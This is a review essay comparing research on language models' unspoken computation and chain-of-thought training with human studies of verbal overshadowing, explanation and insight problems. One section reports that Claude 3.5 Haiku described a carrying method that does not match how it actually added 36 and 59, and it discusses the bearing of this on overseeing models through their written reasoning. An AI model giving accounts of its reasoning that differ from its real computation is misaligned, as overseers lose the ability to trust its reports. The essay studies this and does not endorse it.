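# Does pressure to verbalize reasoning degrade what models compute nonverbally?

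## What does it mean for a model to compute something without words?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Developers increasingly train and prompt these models to write out their reasoning before answering. The written steps often improve the answers, and people can read them to check for mistakes or misconduct. But most of what a model computes never appears in words. Psychologists have found that describing a face can make people worse at recognizing it, an effect called verbal overshadowing. Pressure to verbalize might do similar damage in a model. Defining that damage requires knowing how a model produces text.

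### How a model writes

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it through a series of layers that each change the numbers a little. In a transformer, the standard design, attention layers move information between positions in the text, while other layers process the information at each position. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes the activations at the first layer as encoding little more than the token's identity, and those at the last layer as encoding a prediction. Multiplying the last layer's activations by a fixed matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to pick the next token. One run from input to next token is called a forward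 pass.

The new token then joins the input and the network runs again. An answer of 300 tokens takes 300 forward passes.

The loop matters because a single pass has a fixed number of layers. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) work out the consequences mathematically in *Ceiling of a Task*. A longer input makes the computation wider but never deeper. Each position can read activations from earlier positions, but only from the layer below, so results from the top layers can return to the bottom only as written tokens. Suppose a model is given a long list of shuffles of five objects and must work out their final arrangement. If it writes down the arrangement after each shuffle, it needs only one easy step at a time. He, Fan and colleagues trained small transformers to write running results of this kind. The models solved lists of every length tested, up to 128 steps, but their accuracy fell to chance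 when the researchers erased the text before the final answer.

A chain of thought is text that a model writes while working towards an answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to produce one by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. Eight examples were enough for PaLM 540B, a large Google model, to set a record on a benchmark of math word problems. Developers now train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought without any examples in the prompt. Nonverbal computation is whatever a model works out in its activations without writing it down. Reasoning models do a lot of this too, since a forward pass has to choose every word of the chain.

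### 36 + 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59 in its activations. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated functions, so the researchers built a more readable stand-in for the network. It uses 30 million components called features, which often match a recognizable concept such as "a number ending in 9". The researchers mapped which features influenced which others on the way to an answer. They checked maps of this kind by suppressing or swapping features in the original model and observing what changed.

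Two paths ran in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other dealt only with the last digit, where a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a sum ending in 5. For that step the network has in effect memorized the addition table for single digits. The model output 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5, and nothing in this account corresponds to carrying a 1.

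The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998, which is good evidence that the feature influences the prediction and doesn't just correlate with it.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model for 36 + 59 in one word, got 95, and asked how it had got the answer. It described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, add the tens. They also traced how the model produced this 95 and found the same set of features as before. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, offers a reason for the mismatch. A model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but it has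 to learn to do arithmetic in its head without such a guide. It learns the two skills separately, so its explanation need not match its computation.

One addition example is limited evidence. The tracing method gave the team satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. The stand-in model also only approximates the real network. Other researchers have also found models adding in unfamiliar ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that three mid-sized models represent numbers as a helix and add by manipulating it.

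Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, calls the evidence from Lindsey and colleagues suggestive rather than definitive, and Dalton's own experiments show why it is hard to be sure that a model does *not* carry. Probes, simple classifiers trained to read one piece of information from activations, recovered the carries in multi-digit sums from Olmo-3-7B, an open model. But when Dalton tried to flip a carry inside the network, even the most successful method produced the predicted answer on at most 12.5% of test pairs. The experiments therefore gave no sign that the model relied on the carries the probes had found. The mismatch between method and explanation looks solid for Claude 3.5 Haiku on this one sum, but it is much weaker as a claim about how language models add in general.

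Nonverbal computation also includes things a model could put into words if someone asked. *Verbalizable Representations* introduces a technique that lists the words a model's activations make it more likely to produce, now or later. In one test described in Anthropic's summary of that paper, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers told Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The copied sentence contained no arithmetic, but "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the activations. In another test, researchers asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the activations before the model answered, and when the researchers replaced it with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

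This reportable content never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. When the researchers removed it, Claude still wrote fluently, but its multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero. The remaining processing is more automatic, and models have trouble reporting it. It probably includes the shortcuts behind 36 + 59, since the model described the textbook method when asked how it added the numbers, but this inference combines two studies of different models.

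### Where the pressure comes from

Verbalization pressure is any prompt, training example or reward that pushes a model to put its reasoning into words. The reasoning model R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a useful example because its developers applied all three, as *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) explains.

The mildest form of pressure is a prompt, such as a set of worked examples, the phrase "Let's think step by step", or a fixed template like DeepSeek's, which told the model to reason first and answer afterwards. A prompt alone doesn't change the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so it can make an answer worse but can't remove an ability.

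Fine-tuning on written steps changes the model's weights. DeepSeek-AI collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human-like style and trained the model to imitate them. It had built an earlier version, R1-Zero, without such examples because it hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model could discover.

R1-Zero learned instead from outcome reward, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer and ignores the wording of the reasoning. A program checked mathematical results against the known solution and ran code against test cases. A separate format reward checked that the reasoning sat between the right tags, regardless of its content. Neither reward depended on length, but the template had the model write out reasoning before every answer, so it could earn more reward by using that text better. Over training, R1-Zero's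 score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its reasoning grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek-AI added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. This kind of reward shapes the text whether or not that improves the answer.

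R1 went through all of these, so comparing the finished model with the one DeepSeek started from could not show which pressure caused a given change.

### Telling the harms apart

Interference means that a model performs worse while it is verbalizing and recovers when it no longer has to. The test is to give one model the same questions under two prompts, one asking for an immediate answer and the other for written steps. On average, the steps help. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) found that, across 25 tasks, LLaMA 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, scored 46% when answering directly and 69% with a chain of thought. On some tasks, however, models do worse with the steps.

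A lower score with step-by-step prompting shows interference at most. The weights are the same under both prompts, so the model has lost no ability and does better again when the prompt doesn't ask for steps. Sometimes the drop doesn't even show interference. Dalton found that the final Olmo checkpoint sometimes never stopped writing, and a test that marks unfinished answers wrong would record this failure to stop as a loss of accuracy.

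A lasting loss is a drop in ability that remains after training even when the prompt asks for no written reasoning. To detect one, researchers have to measure how well the model does when it must answer at once (its answer-only ability) before and after training, using the same questions and prompt. They also need a second copy of the model, trained for as long on the same problems but without the written steps, because any further training can weaken old skills. Testing only the trained model, with and without steps, isn't enough because the gap between the two scores can grow without any loss. For example, a model might score 60% answer-only and 70% with a chain of thought before training, then 60% and 90% afterwards. The gap triples because the chain-of-thought score rises, while answer-only ability stays the same.

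Dalton's study comes close to this design. It tested three successive checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B on sums of two, four and six digits, using "Answer Only" and "Free CoT" prompts. Only the last checkpoint was significantly more accurate when it wrote out its steps, by 6.2 percentage points. But the first checkpoint had already been fine-tuned on data that included reasoning, so the study has no baseline from before that training. The accuracy comparison also includes only the problems that a checkpoint finished under both prompts, so each checkpoint is scored on a different set.

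When a model's answer-only accuracy clearly drops, the model may have lost the computation, or it may still perform it without the result reaching the output. Mehrafarin and Konstas altered a single list of activations just before LLaMA began a short answer, and its direct accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, well above its score with a chain of thought. They built each alteration from activations they had already sorted by whether they led to the right answer on that same question, so the model could not reach 85% unaided. The result still suggests that answer-only tests can understate what a model can compute.

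Something similar may happen during training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed an Olmo model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's accuracy at recalling information from its context fell from 0.590 to 0.510, while a probe on its activations showed no trend. The paper warns that failing to detect a trend does not prove the information stayed constant. Still, running a probe alongside the answer-only test helps distinguish a lost computation from an unused one. A probe may also read information that the model doesn't use, since Dalton's carries were readable but had no demonstrated effect on the answer.

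A model misreports when its explanation does not match the computation that produced its answer. Accuracy scores can't reveal this, because the answer can still be correct, as Claude's answer of 95 was. To detect it, researchers need to compare the explanation with separate evidence of how the model reached the answer, from tracing or from interventions on the network.

Claude described the carrying method after it had answered, so the description could not have affected the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and its tokens feed every later forward pass. If Claude had first written that 6 + 9 = 15 and that it was carrying the 1, that 1 would have been part of the input and the final answer could have depended on it, although Claude would still have computed each small sum in its activations. Researchers can test for this dependence by altering the written steps and checking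 whether the answer changes. The result matters to anyone who hopes to oversee a model by reading its reasoning.

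## Does describing a face make people worse at recognizing it?

In *Verbal Overshadowing of Visual Memories*, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) reported that describing a face made people worse at recognizing it, even though going over a memory usually strengthens it. They showed people a 44-second video of a staged bank robbery, then kept them busy with an unrelated task for 20 minutes. Half the participants then spent five minutes describing the robber's face in writing, while the other half (the controls) listed US states and their capitals. Everyone then saw eight photographs, including one of the robber, and was asked to pick him out or say he wasn't there. Of the 44 people who had described him, 17 picked the right photograph (39%), compared with 28 of the 44 controls (64%).

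The people who described the face had stopped writing by the time they saw the photographs, so whatever made them worse at recognizing it must have carried over from the description. A chain of thought can carry over into a model's answer in much the same way.

### How well the finding has held up

Later experiments mostly showed smaller effects, and some showed no effect or the opposite one. A meta-analysis by Meissner and Brigham (2001) found a small but reliable loss. Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, reanalyzed the same data and estimated the loss at about 12 percentage points. That estimate may be too high, because researchers seem to have left failed attempts unpublished. Francis (2012) calculated that the published experiments contained more significant results than such small samples should produce.

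Alogna and colleagues therefore organized a much larger test. They worked out a protocol with Schooler, and 31 laboratories registered their plans before collecting data from 3,727 people. The protocol mistakenly had people describe the robber straight after the video and then do a crossword for 20 minutes, whereas the 1990 experiment had put the 20-minute task first. After one laboratory noticed, and before anyone had analyzed the results, the organizers arranged a second round in the original order, in which 22 of the laboratories tested another 2,055 people.

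People who described the robber immediately picked him 4 percentage points less often than controls did (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 7.2). For people who described him after 20 minutes, the loss was 16 points (12.1 to 20.5). When the description was immediate, no single laboratory had a clear result and about a third found describers slightly more accurate, so the loss was clear only in the pooled data. When it was delayed, describers did worse in all 22 laboratories. Schooler (2014) called the results "unequivocal support" for the effect, which seems fair for the delayed version.

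### Which delay matters?

Swapping the order of the tasks lengthened the wait between seeing the robber and describing him, but it also shortened the wait between describing him and seeing the lineup. Either change could explain why the loss grew from 4 points to 16.

The answer matters for police work because witnesses rarely describe a criminal within seconds of the crime. If describing a face later impairs recognition, many identifications are at risk, but few are if the impairment occurs only when a lineup immediately follows the description.

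Protzko, Lundmark and colleagues tried to narrow this down in *Nonlinear effect amplification*, using the same video in two online studies. In the first, in 2020, 4,501 American adults waited 5, 10, 15 or 20 minutes after the video, then either described the robber or named capitals. The loss from describing the robber was close to zero at 5 and 10 minutes, and 6 or 7 points at 15 and 20. But everyone saw the lineup about 25 minutes after the video, so people who waited longer to describe the robber still had less time between the description and the lineup.

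Their second study, with 3,174 people, used waits of 11, 12.5 and 14 minutes and found losses of 3, 5 and 8 points, though only the last was statistically significant. The 14-minute group saw the lineup straight after describing the robber, while the 15-minute group in the first study waited another five minutes, but their losses were about the same. Protzko and colleagues take this as evidence that the time before the description matters more than the time after it. They also argue that the harm sets in suddenly, between 12 and 14 minutes. A curve with bends fit their seven averages better than a straight line, but each average has a standard error of about 3 points, so the exact timing is doubtful.

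The title of a 2022 replication in the *Journal of Cognitive Psychology*, listed in Loterre, a French database of scientific terms, gives the opposite result, that when the lineup immediately follows the description, the loss in recognition does not depend on how long people waited to describe the face. Dehon, Vanootighem and Brédart (2013), in *Verbal overshadowing of face memory does occur in children too!*, inserted a full day either before or after the description and found no sign that the delay affected accuracy. They tested 509 people, from seven-year-olds to adults. Overall, 39% of describers recognized the target, compared with 64% of controls. They also filmed a new video, a two-minute close-up of a man's face, which helps show that the effect isn't specific to the 1990 robbery footage.

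So the loss is real, but nobody has established which gap controls its size.

### Three explanations

In *Why do words hurt*, Chin and Schooler (2008) review three competing explanations: describing a face damages the memory of it, makes that memory harder to use, or only changes how people answer.

According to the content account, describing a face does harm because words capture faces badly, so the description leaves a poor verbal record that competes with the visual memory or distorts it. If so, worse descriptions should do more harm. Meissner, Brigham and Kelley (2001) found some support for this. Describing a face impaired recognition more when they pushed people to write down as many details as possible, even if unsure, and less when they warned people not to guess. But several other experiments, including those by Dehon and colleagues, showed no link between the accuracy of a description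 and success in the lineup.

Schooler (2002), in *Verbalization Produces a Transfer Inappropriate Processing Shift*, defended a different explanation, the processing-shift account. People recognize a face as a whole, from the way its features fit together, but they have to describe it feature by feature. They may still be looking at faces that way when they reach the lineup. On this account, the visual memory is intact but people use the wrong method to search it. If so, the quality of the description shouldn't matter, and the harm should spread to faces that nobody described. Consistent with this, Dodson, Johnson and Schooler (1997) found that people who described a different face, such as a parent's, also became worse at recognizing the target. The harm should also fade as people return to their normal way of looking at faces, which would make it interference rather than lasting loss.

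Clare and Lewandowsky (2004) suggested that describing a face may make people less willing to choose anyone, without harming their memory of the face. Describing a face is difficult, and the difficulty may make people doubt their memory. This criterion-shift account predicts that describers will answer "not present" more often, and so pick both the culprit and innocent people less often. It also predicts that the drop in correct identifications will disappear when everyone has to choose someone, which Clare and Lewandowsky found.

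The counts from Alogna and colleagues fit this account surprisingly well. In the delayed version, 25% of both describers and controls picked a wrong face. But 37% of describers answered "not present", compared with 21% of controls, and that difference makes up the whole 16-point loss.

### Worse memory or more caution?

That pattern doesn't prove that memory was unharmed, because someone whose memory has faded may also answer "not present". Mickes and Wixted (2015) argued that the existing experiments could not settle this because every lineup contained the culprit. Researchers also need to know how often people pick an innocent person when the culprit is absent. If describers also make that mistake less often, their identifications could deserve more trust than those of people who never described the face.

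Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes (2018) ran the missing test in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*. They reused the robbery video but left the robber out of about half the lineups. They also used showups, in which a witness sees a single photograph and decides whether it shows the culprit. They analyzed data from about 3,900 people across four experiments.

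Their main measure was discriminability, which is how well people can tell the culprit from an innocent person, regardless of how willing they are to choose. They estimated it by plotting the rate of correct identifications against the rate of false ones at different levels of confidence. More cautious people make fewer identifications of both kinds, which puts them lower on the same curve, while people with a worse memory have a different, lower curve.

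| Test | When people described the robber | Picked the robber (describers / controls) | Picked an innocent suspect (describers / controls) | Discriminability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lineup of six | At once | 52% / 49% | 9% / 11% | No significant difference |
| Lineup of six | After 20 minutes | 38% / 62% | 7% / 9% | Worse for describers |
| Single photograph | At once | 57% / 65% | 18% / 29% | No significant difference |
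| Single photograph | After 20 minutes | 43% / 68% | 17% / 25% | Worse for describers |

People who described the robber were more cautious in all four experiments, as Clare and Lewandowsky would expect. Their discriminability fell only when they gave the description after a delay, and caution alone can't explain that drop. The small loss in the first round of the 2014 replication could therefore be mostly due to caution, while the larger loss in the second round probably also reflects some impairment of recognition.

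Even then, confident identifications remained fairly reliable. In the delayed lineup experiment, when people who had described the face identified a suspect with high confidence, they were correct 91% of the time, compared with 95% for controls. The difference was not statistically significant.

Protzko and colleagues tried to separate caution from memory by excluding everyone who answered "not present". Most of the loss at 15 minutes remained, but the loss at 20 minutes disappeared. It is hard to see why memory would suffer at 15 minutes and recover by 20. Their lineups always included the robber, which makes this a weaker test than the one Wilson and colleagues used.

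Wilson and colleagues suspected that a late description does more damage because it contains less useful detail. They listed ten words that could help tell the robber from the other men in the lineup and ten that fitted all of them, such as "white" and "male". People who wrote their descriptions after 20 minutes used fewer of the helpful words than people who wrote sooner, but about as many of the unhelpful ones.

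Wilson and colleagues then gave the descriptions to 128 students who had never seen the video and asked them to find the robber among eight photographs. The success rate was 14% with descriptions written immediately and 3% with late ones. Guessing would give about 13%, so even the early descriptions were nearly useless, and the late ones may have pointed readers towards the wrong men. The groups were small (roughly nine successes against two), but the result supports the content account. If witnesses rely on what they have just written, a description that fits everyone in the lineup could mislead them.

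### A neural network that mixes up faces

Hatano, Ueno and colleagues (2015), in *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy*, built a small neural network to show how describing a face could disrupt recognition. They drew 64 simple faces by combining four types of eyes, four noses and four mouths. The network had only two labels for each feature, such as "drooping" and "slanted" for eyes, and each label covered two of the four types. A full description used three labels, one for each feature, so it fitted eight faces equally well.

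The network received a blurred image of a face. It had one output layer for a sharp version of the image and another, with six units, for the labels. Both were connected to the input through a single hidden layer of just 20 units, which images and labels had to share. Signals could travel in either direction.

Hatano and colleagues trained five copies of the network on 32 of the faces. Each copy first learned to turn the blurred image into the sharp one. Training on this task then continued while the copy also learned to produce the right labels from an image and an image from the labels. It could never do the last task perfectly, because the same labels could fit more than one face. By the end, the networks reproduced all 32 trained faces correctly and 84% of the 32 new ones.

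The researchers then needed a way for the network to report whether a face was old or new. They used the fact that a trained face tends to push each output unit close to 0 or 1, while an unfamiliar face leaves more units in between. For a unit with activity *a*, they calculated:

1 + *a* log₂ *a* + (1 − *a*) log₂(1 − *a*)

This equals 0 when *a* is 0.5 and approaches 1 as *a* nears either extreme. Averaging it over the whole image gave a familiarity score, and any face that scored above 0.942 counted as old. With that cut-off, the networks accepted all the old faces but rejected only 30% of the new ones, for an overall accuracy of 65%. Hatano and colleagues had chosen the cut-off to roughly match people's accuracy without verbalizing, so the match is not evidence for the model.

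To imitate verbalization, they switched on some of the label units, let the activity spread through the network for ten steps, and then presented a face. In one example, the labels were drooping eyes, a long nose and a downturned mouth, and the network had trained on a face that matched all of them. The labels alone moved the hidden layer close to its usual pattern for that face. The researchers then presented a new face that fitted the same labels but had bigger eyes. The network could distinguish the two faces without the labels, but when the labels were switched on first, the hidden layer stayed near the old pattern and the network reproduced the old face instead of the new one.

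When the labels fitted both the old and the new faces, accuracy fell from 65% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. When they fitted only the old faces, accuracy was 66%, so verbalizing did no harm. This agrees with experiments in which people lost accuracy only if the other faces in the test resembled the target.

The simulations also offer an answer to two objections to the content account. One is that accurate descriptions don't reliably improve recognition. In the network, recognition depended on how well the description distinguished the target from the other faces. Labels that were completely right for both the target and the other faces gave 50% accuracy, while labels that were one-third right for the target and completely wrong for the others gave 62%. Researchers who scored descriptions only against the target would have missed this effect.

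The other objection is Dodson, Johnson and Schooler's finding that describing an unrelated face also impairs recognition. Hatano and colleagues activated labels in their network that didn't match the test face, then removed them before presenting the face. Accuracy still dropped to 50%, because leftover activity made the hidden layer start too far from the right pattern. The network has no separate verbal and visual modes to switch between, so the finding doesn't have to mean that people switch modes either.

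These results show that the mechanism can work, but they are much weaker evidence that it operates in people. The faces were very simple, and some of the five networks showed little effect. The network's errors also seem to differ from people's. In the example above, it mistook a new face for an old one, whereas people in the 2014 replication mostly erred by answering "not present". The network also has no counterpart to a witness becoming more cautious.

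The model is still useful as an illustration of interference. Switching on the labels changed the network's activations but not its connection weights. The network lost no ability, and the disruption occurred because words and images had to share a small internal space.

### When perception outruns vocabulary

If describing something impairs recognition because words are too coarse, the effect should be largest in people who can perceive much more than they can describe. Melcher and Schooler (1996) tested this by comparing people who knew little about wine, amateurs who drank it regularly, and trained connoisseurs. Describing a wine made only the amateurs worse at recognizing it later. Amateurs have learned to taste differences between wines but lack the vocabulary to describe them, whereas novices have little of either skill and connoisseurs have plenty of both.

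*Verbal Overshadowing of Memories for Fencing Movements Is Mediated by Expertise* (Defrasne Ait-Said, Maquestiaux and Didierjean, 2014) tested for the same pattern in memory for movement. The 92 participants were people who had never fenced, recreational fencers who trained twice a week, and experts such as instructors and top-level competitors. In each of seven trials, they watched a roughly three-second clip four times, spent five minutes either describing the movements in writing or doing a word puzzle, and then tried to pick the clip from a set of four.

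Describing the movements lowered the recreational fencers' accuracy from 93% to 81%. It raised the novices' accuracy from 70% to 90%, perhaps because putting the sequence into words made them break it into separate moves. The experts scored 96% or 97% either way. Each group had only 15 or 16 people, and the test may have been too easy to reveal a small effect in the experts.

Describing a movement can also make people worse at performing it, as opposed to recognizing it. Defrasne Ait-Said and colleagues recount that skilled golfers can putt worse after describing a putt. Even beginners can, if they learned in a way that encouraged them to rely on feel instead of explicit rules. The effect seems to depend on whether people can put their skill into words.

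The best evidence for this comes from another experiment by Melcher and Schooler (2004), because they trained their participants instead of comparing groups that already differed in expertise. Some participants practiced sorting photographs of mushrooms quickly, and others heard a lecture on mushrooms' structure and visible features. After this training, describing a mushroom impaired recognition in those who had practiced sorting and improved it in those who had heard the lecture. By that logic, a language model would be most at risk on tasks like 36 + 59, where Claude 3.5 Haiku had learned a different method from the one it could describe.

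## When does explaining hurt people, and when does it help?

People put thoughts into words when they describe a face, talk to themselves while they work, or give reasons for what they have done. In the 1980s, the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon reviewed experiments on the last two kinds of talk to find out whether researchers could trust what people say while solving a problem. In *Thoughts Beyond Words*, Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) summarize the review's conclusions and dispute one of them.

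Ericsson and Simon concluded that saying thoughts aloud doesn't change the thinking if the thoughts are already in words, as when someone mutters the partial results while working out 24 × 36. They expected that describing a mental image, such as a sofa being turned to fit through a doorway, would slow people down without changing their thinking, because they have to translate the image into words. But when people are asked for reasons, they look for information they would otherwise have ignored, and that can change the result.

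Verbal overshadowing poses a problem for the claim about translation, because describing a face changed the result. Ericsson and Simon could reply that the witnesses were told to describe the robber from memory, whereas their claim was about people talking freely during a task. Pressure on a language model to verbalize can require voicing, translating or giving reasons.

### Rules with exceptions

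*The Hazards of Explanation* (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, 2013) reports the human experiments that most resemble training a model on explanations. In the first, 240 people learned to sort ten invented vehicles into two categories, "Dax" and "Kez". Each vehicle's description listed five features. One was a color unique to that vehicle. Another was a clue about climate, such as heavy insulation for a Dax or use on safaris for a Kez. The other three (transmission, seat covers and number of doors) did not help with sorting.

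People could therefore succeed by noticing the climate rule or by memorizing ten colors. For some participants the rule always worked. For the others, the researchers swapped the climate clues of one Dax and one Kez in every round, so the rule failed for two of the ten vehicles while the colors still identified them all.

In each round, people guessed each vehicle's category, learned the right answer and then had seven seconds to study the description. During those seconds, one group had to explain aloud why the vehicle might belong to its category, while the other group said aloud whatever they were thinking. Each person continued until they had sorted all ten vehicles correctly in one round or had completed 15 rounds.

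When the rule had exceptions, people who explained learned more slowly than people who only thought aloud, and 52% of them never managed a perfect round, compared with 25% of the think-aloud group. When the rule was reliable, the explainers were slightly faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups were told to talk, so talking alone can't account for the harm.

Williams and colleagues then showed people single features and asked which category each one belonged to. The explainers knew the climate clues better and the colors worse. This was true even when the rule had no exceptions, so explaining hurt their knowledge of the colors without slowing their learning. When the two kinds of clue conflicted, as in a vehicle with a Dax's color and a Kez's light insulation, the explainers followed the rule more often.

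Nobody had to explain anything during these later tests, so the effect outlasted the request to explain, whereas interference would have ended with it. People had failed to learn the colors rather than permanently lost what they knew, and more practice might have made up for it.

A second experiment, with 164 people, replaced the vehicles with descriptions of ten individuals who either rarely or frequently gave to charity. Age and personality both predicted giving; in one version, younger and more outgoing people rarely gave. For some participants, each pattern had two exceptions, though they could still identify everyone by name and picture. One group explained each person's behavior while studying it. The control group expected to explain it later, so both groups had reason to think an explanation existed.

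Explaining again made no significant difference when the patterns were reliable, and led to more errors when they had exceptions. The explainers did significantly worse on the exceptions by the second of five rounds, and still did worse in the last. They also made slightly more errors on the people who fitted the patterns, though one might have expected fewer. Williams and colleagues suggest that the explainers switched to the other pattern when one failed, instead of giving up on patterns.

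Their account of the harm draws on a theory from the philosophy of science, in which explaining a fact means showing that it fits a broad pattern. For example, "It's built for cold climates" sounds like a reason for a vehicle to be a Dax, while "It's blue" doesn't, although the color is the more reliable clue. On this account, people who have to keep producing explanations will keep looking for rules and neglect individual cases. The same tendency can be useful. In *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, Williams and Lombrozo had earlier found that explaining made people more likely to discover patterns that covered many cases, even when other patterns were easier to notice.

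If explaining only made people pay more attention, it should have helped them learn the colors too. The prompt also didn't mention rules. It was about one vehicle at a time, which should have drawn people towards that vehicle's details.

A computer error destroyed nearly all the recordings from both experiments, so nobody can check what participants said when they explained, or whether those who stated the rule most confidently were the ones who missed the exceptions. The researchers also designed the tasks to bring out the harm from explaining. With noisier data, ignoring occasional exceptions can be the better way to learn.

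These experiments closely resemble fine-tuning a model on written steps, since both pair a correct answer with an explanation. But the people came up with their own explanations instead of imitating someone else's.

### Problems that need a sudden insight

The vehicle experiment had no silent group, so it could not show whether thinking aloud itself does harm. Schooler and colleagues had tested this on insight problems, which most people can solve, but usually only after getting stuck and then suddenly seeing the answer. In one familiar example, a man dies in a car accident and his injured son is taken to hospital, where the doctor says, "This child is my son!" The solution is that the doctor is the boy's mother.

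In the first of four experiments, 86 students had six minutes to work on each problem. After two minutes, the researchers interrupted them for a minute and a half. Some students wrote down everything they could remember about how they had been trying to solve the problem, while others did a crossword. The writers solved 36% of the problems and the crossword group 46%. A second experiment, with 123 students, added a group that worked without a break, to check whether the crossword had helped by giving students a rest. That group solved 51%, the crossword group 47% and the writers 37%, so rest did not explain why the crossword group did better than the writers.

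Much of the gap in the first experiment appeared before anyone had written anything. In the first two minutes, the writers solved 15% of the problems and the crossword group solved 22%. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but if it was real, knowing they would have to report their strategies may have been enough to disturb the writers' thinking.

Writing about strategies is close to giving reasons, which Ericsson and Simon had already warned about. In the last two experiments, students therefore only had to say whatever crossed their minds as they worked, with a reminder to keep talking after 15 seconds of silence. The third experiment compared three insight problems with three ordinary problems that were about as difficult but could be solved step by step. Thinking aloud hurt performance on the insight problems and made almost no difference on the ordinary ones. In the fourth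 experiment, with about 20 students in each group, the solution rate for insight problems was 35 percentage points lower among students who thought aloud than among those who worked silently. On the ordinary problems, the gap was less than 2 points.

When people who talked did solve a problem, they took about as long as people who worked in silence. This is hard to reconcile with Ericsson and Simon's view that translating thoughts into words only slows people down. Schooler and colleagues think the explanation is how people search their memories. To solve the riddle about the doctor, people have to recall that doctors can be mothers, which the story doesn't bring to mind. People can't describe the search that brings up something new, so having to talk may keep them working with information they already have in mind, because they can describe that work.

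Another possibility is that people who have announced an approach feel obliged to stick to it. The researchers tested this in the fourth experiment by telling some students that they might be stuck in a wrong approach and should try another. Even with this advice, students who were thinking aloud scored 22 points lower than the silent group on insight problems. The advice also created a 29-point gap on the ordinary problems. Perhaps it made people search their memories for a trick where none was needed, and talking disrupted that search as well. If so, the harm depends on how people approach a problem as well as on the problem itself.

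These problems consist entirely of words, unlike faces or wine. *Skimming the surface* (Lane and Schooler, 2004) cites them as evidence that talking can disrupt work on verbal material when the thinking is hard to describe. This matters for the comparison with language models because we can learn little from a prompt's text about whether the model could describe how it reaches an answer.

The evidence is less secure than these large gaps suggest. The last two experiments used the three insight problems that had shown the strongest effect in the first two, so the effect might be much smaller on other insight problems. *The ineffability of insight* (Schooler and Melcher, 1995) again found harm only on insight problems, but it came from the same laboratory. Other researchers have had mixed results. In one experiment, people who thought aloud were behind until past the midpoint of the available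 time, but their final solution rate was not clearly lower. Another set of tests, using puzzles about lilies, socks and coins, found no sign of the effect.

### Jam and posters

When people have to justify a preference, they may change it to fit the reasons they can think of. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students rate strawberry jams and compared their ratings with those of trained tasters. According to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the students tasted five jams, and before rating them, half wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the other half gave reasons for their choice of university major. The correlation with the trained tasters' ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement, was 0.55 for the students who wrote about their majors and only 0.11 for those who analyzed the jams.

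Wilson and Schooler concluded that people focus on whatever is easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam is, even if it had little to do with their first reaction. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. As before, those who analyzed their reasons agreed less with expert opinion. Students who had to evaluate every attribute of every course also agreed less with the experts, apparently because this made the courses seem more alike.

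The MIT Press Reader article points to weaknesses in the jam study. The students' ratings closely matched their written reasons, possibly because the students expected the researchers to check for consistency. Most also tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have written about whatever they could still remember. In an early version of the study, five people explained their reaction to each jam right after tasting it, and they agreed more closely with the experts. That is far too few people to settle the matter, but the delay between tasting and explaining may be part of the problem, as delay seems to be with faces.

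It is also unclear why students should want to agree with experts about jam. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) used a better standard, people's happiness with their own choices. They showed 43 female students five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh, a cartoon of animals in a hot-air balloon and two photographs of cats with captions. Half the students wrote about why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Then, out of the experimenter's sight, each student chose a poster to take home.

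Of the students who had not analyzed the posters, 95% took one of the paintings, compared with 64% of those who had. About 25 days later, a caller asked whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up and how much they liked it. Those who had given reasons were less satisfied, although the two groups had liked their posters about equally when they chose them. The researchers think that giving reasons changed people's tastes only for a while, and that when their usual tastes returned, they were left with a poster chosen on other grounds.

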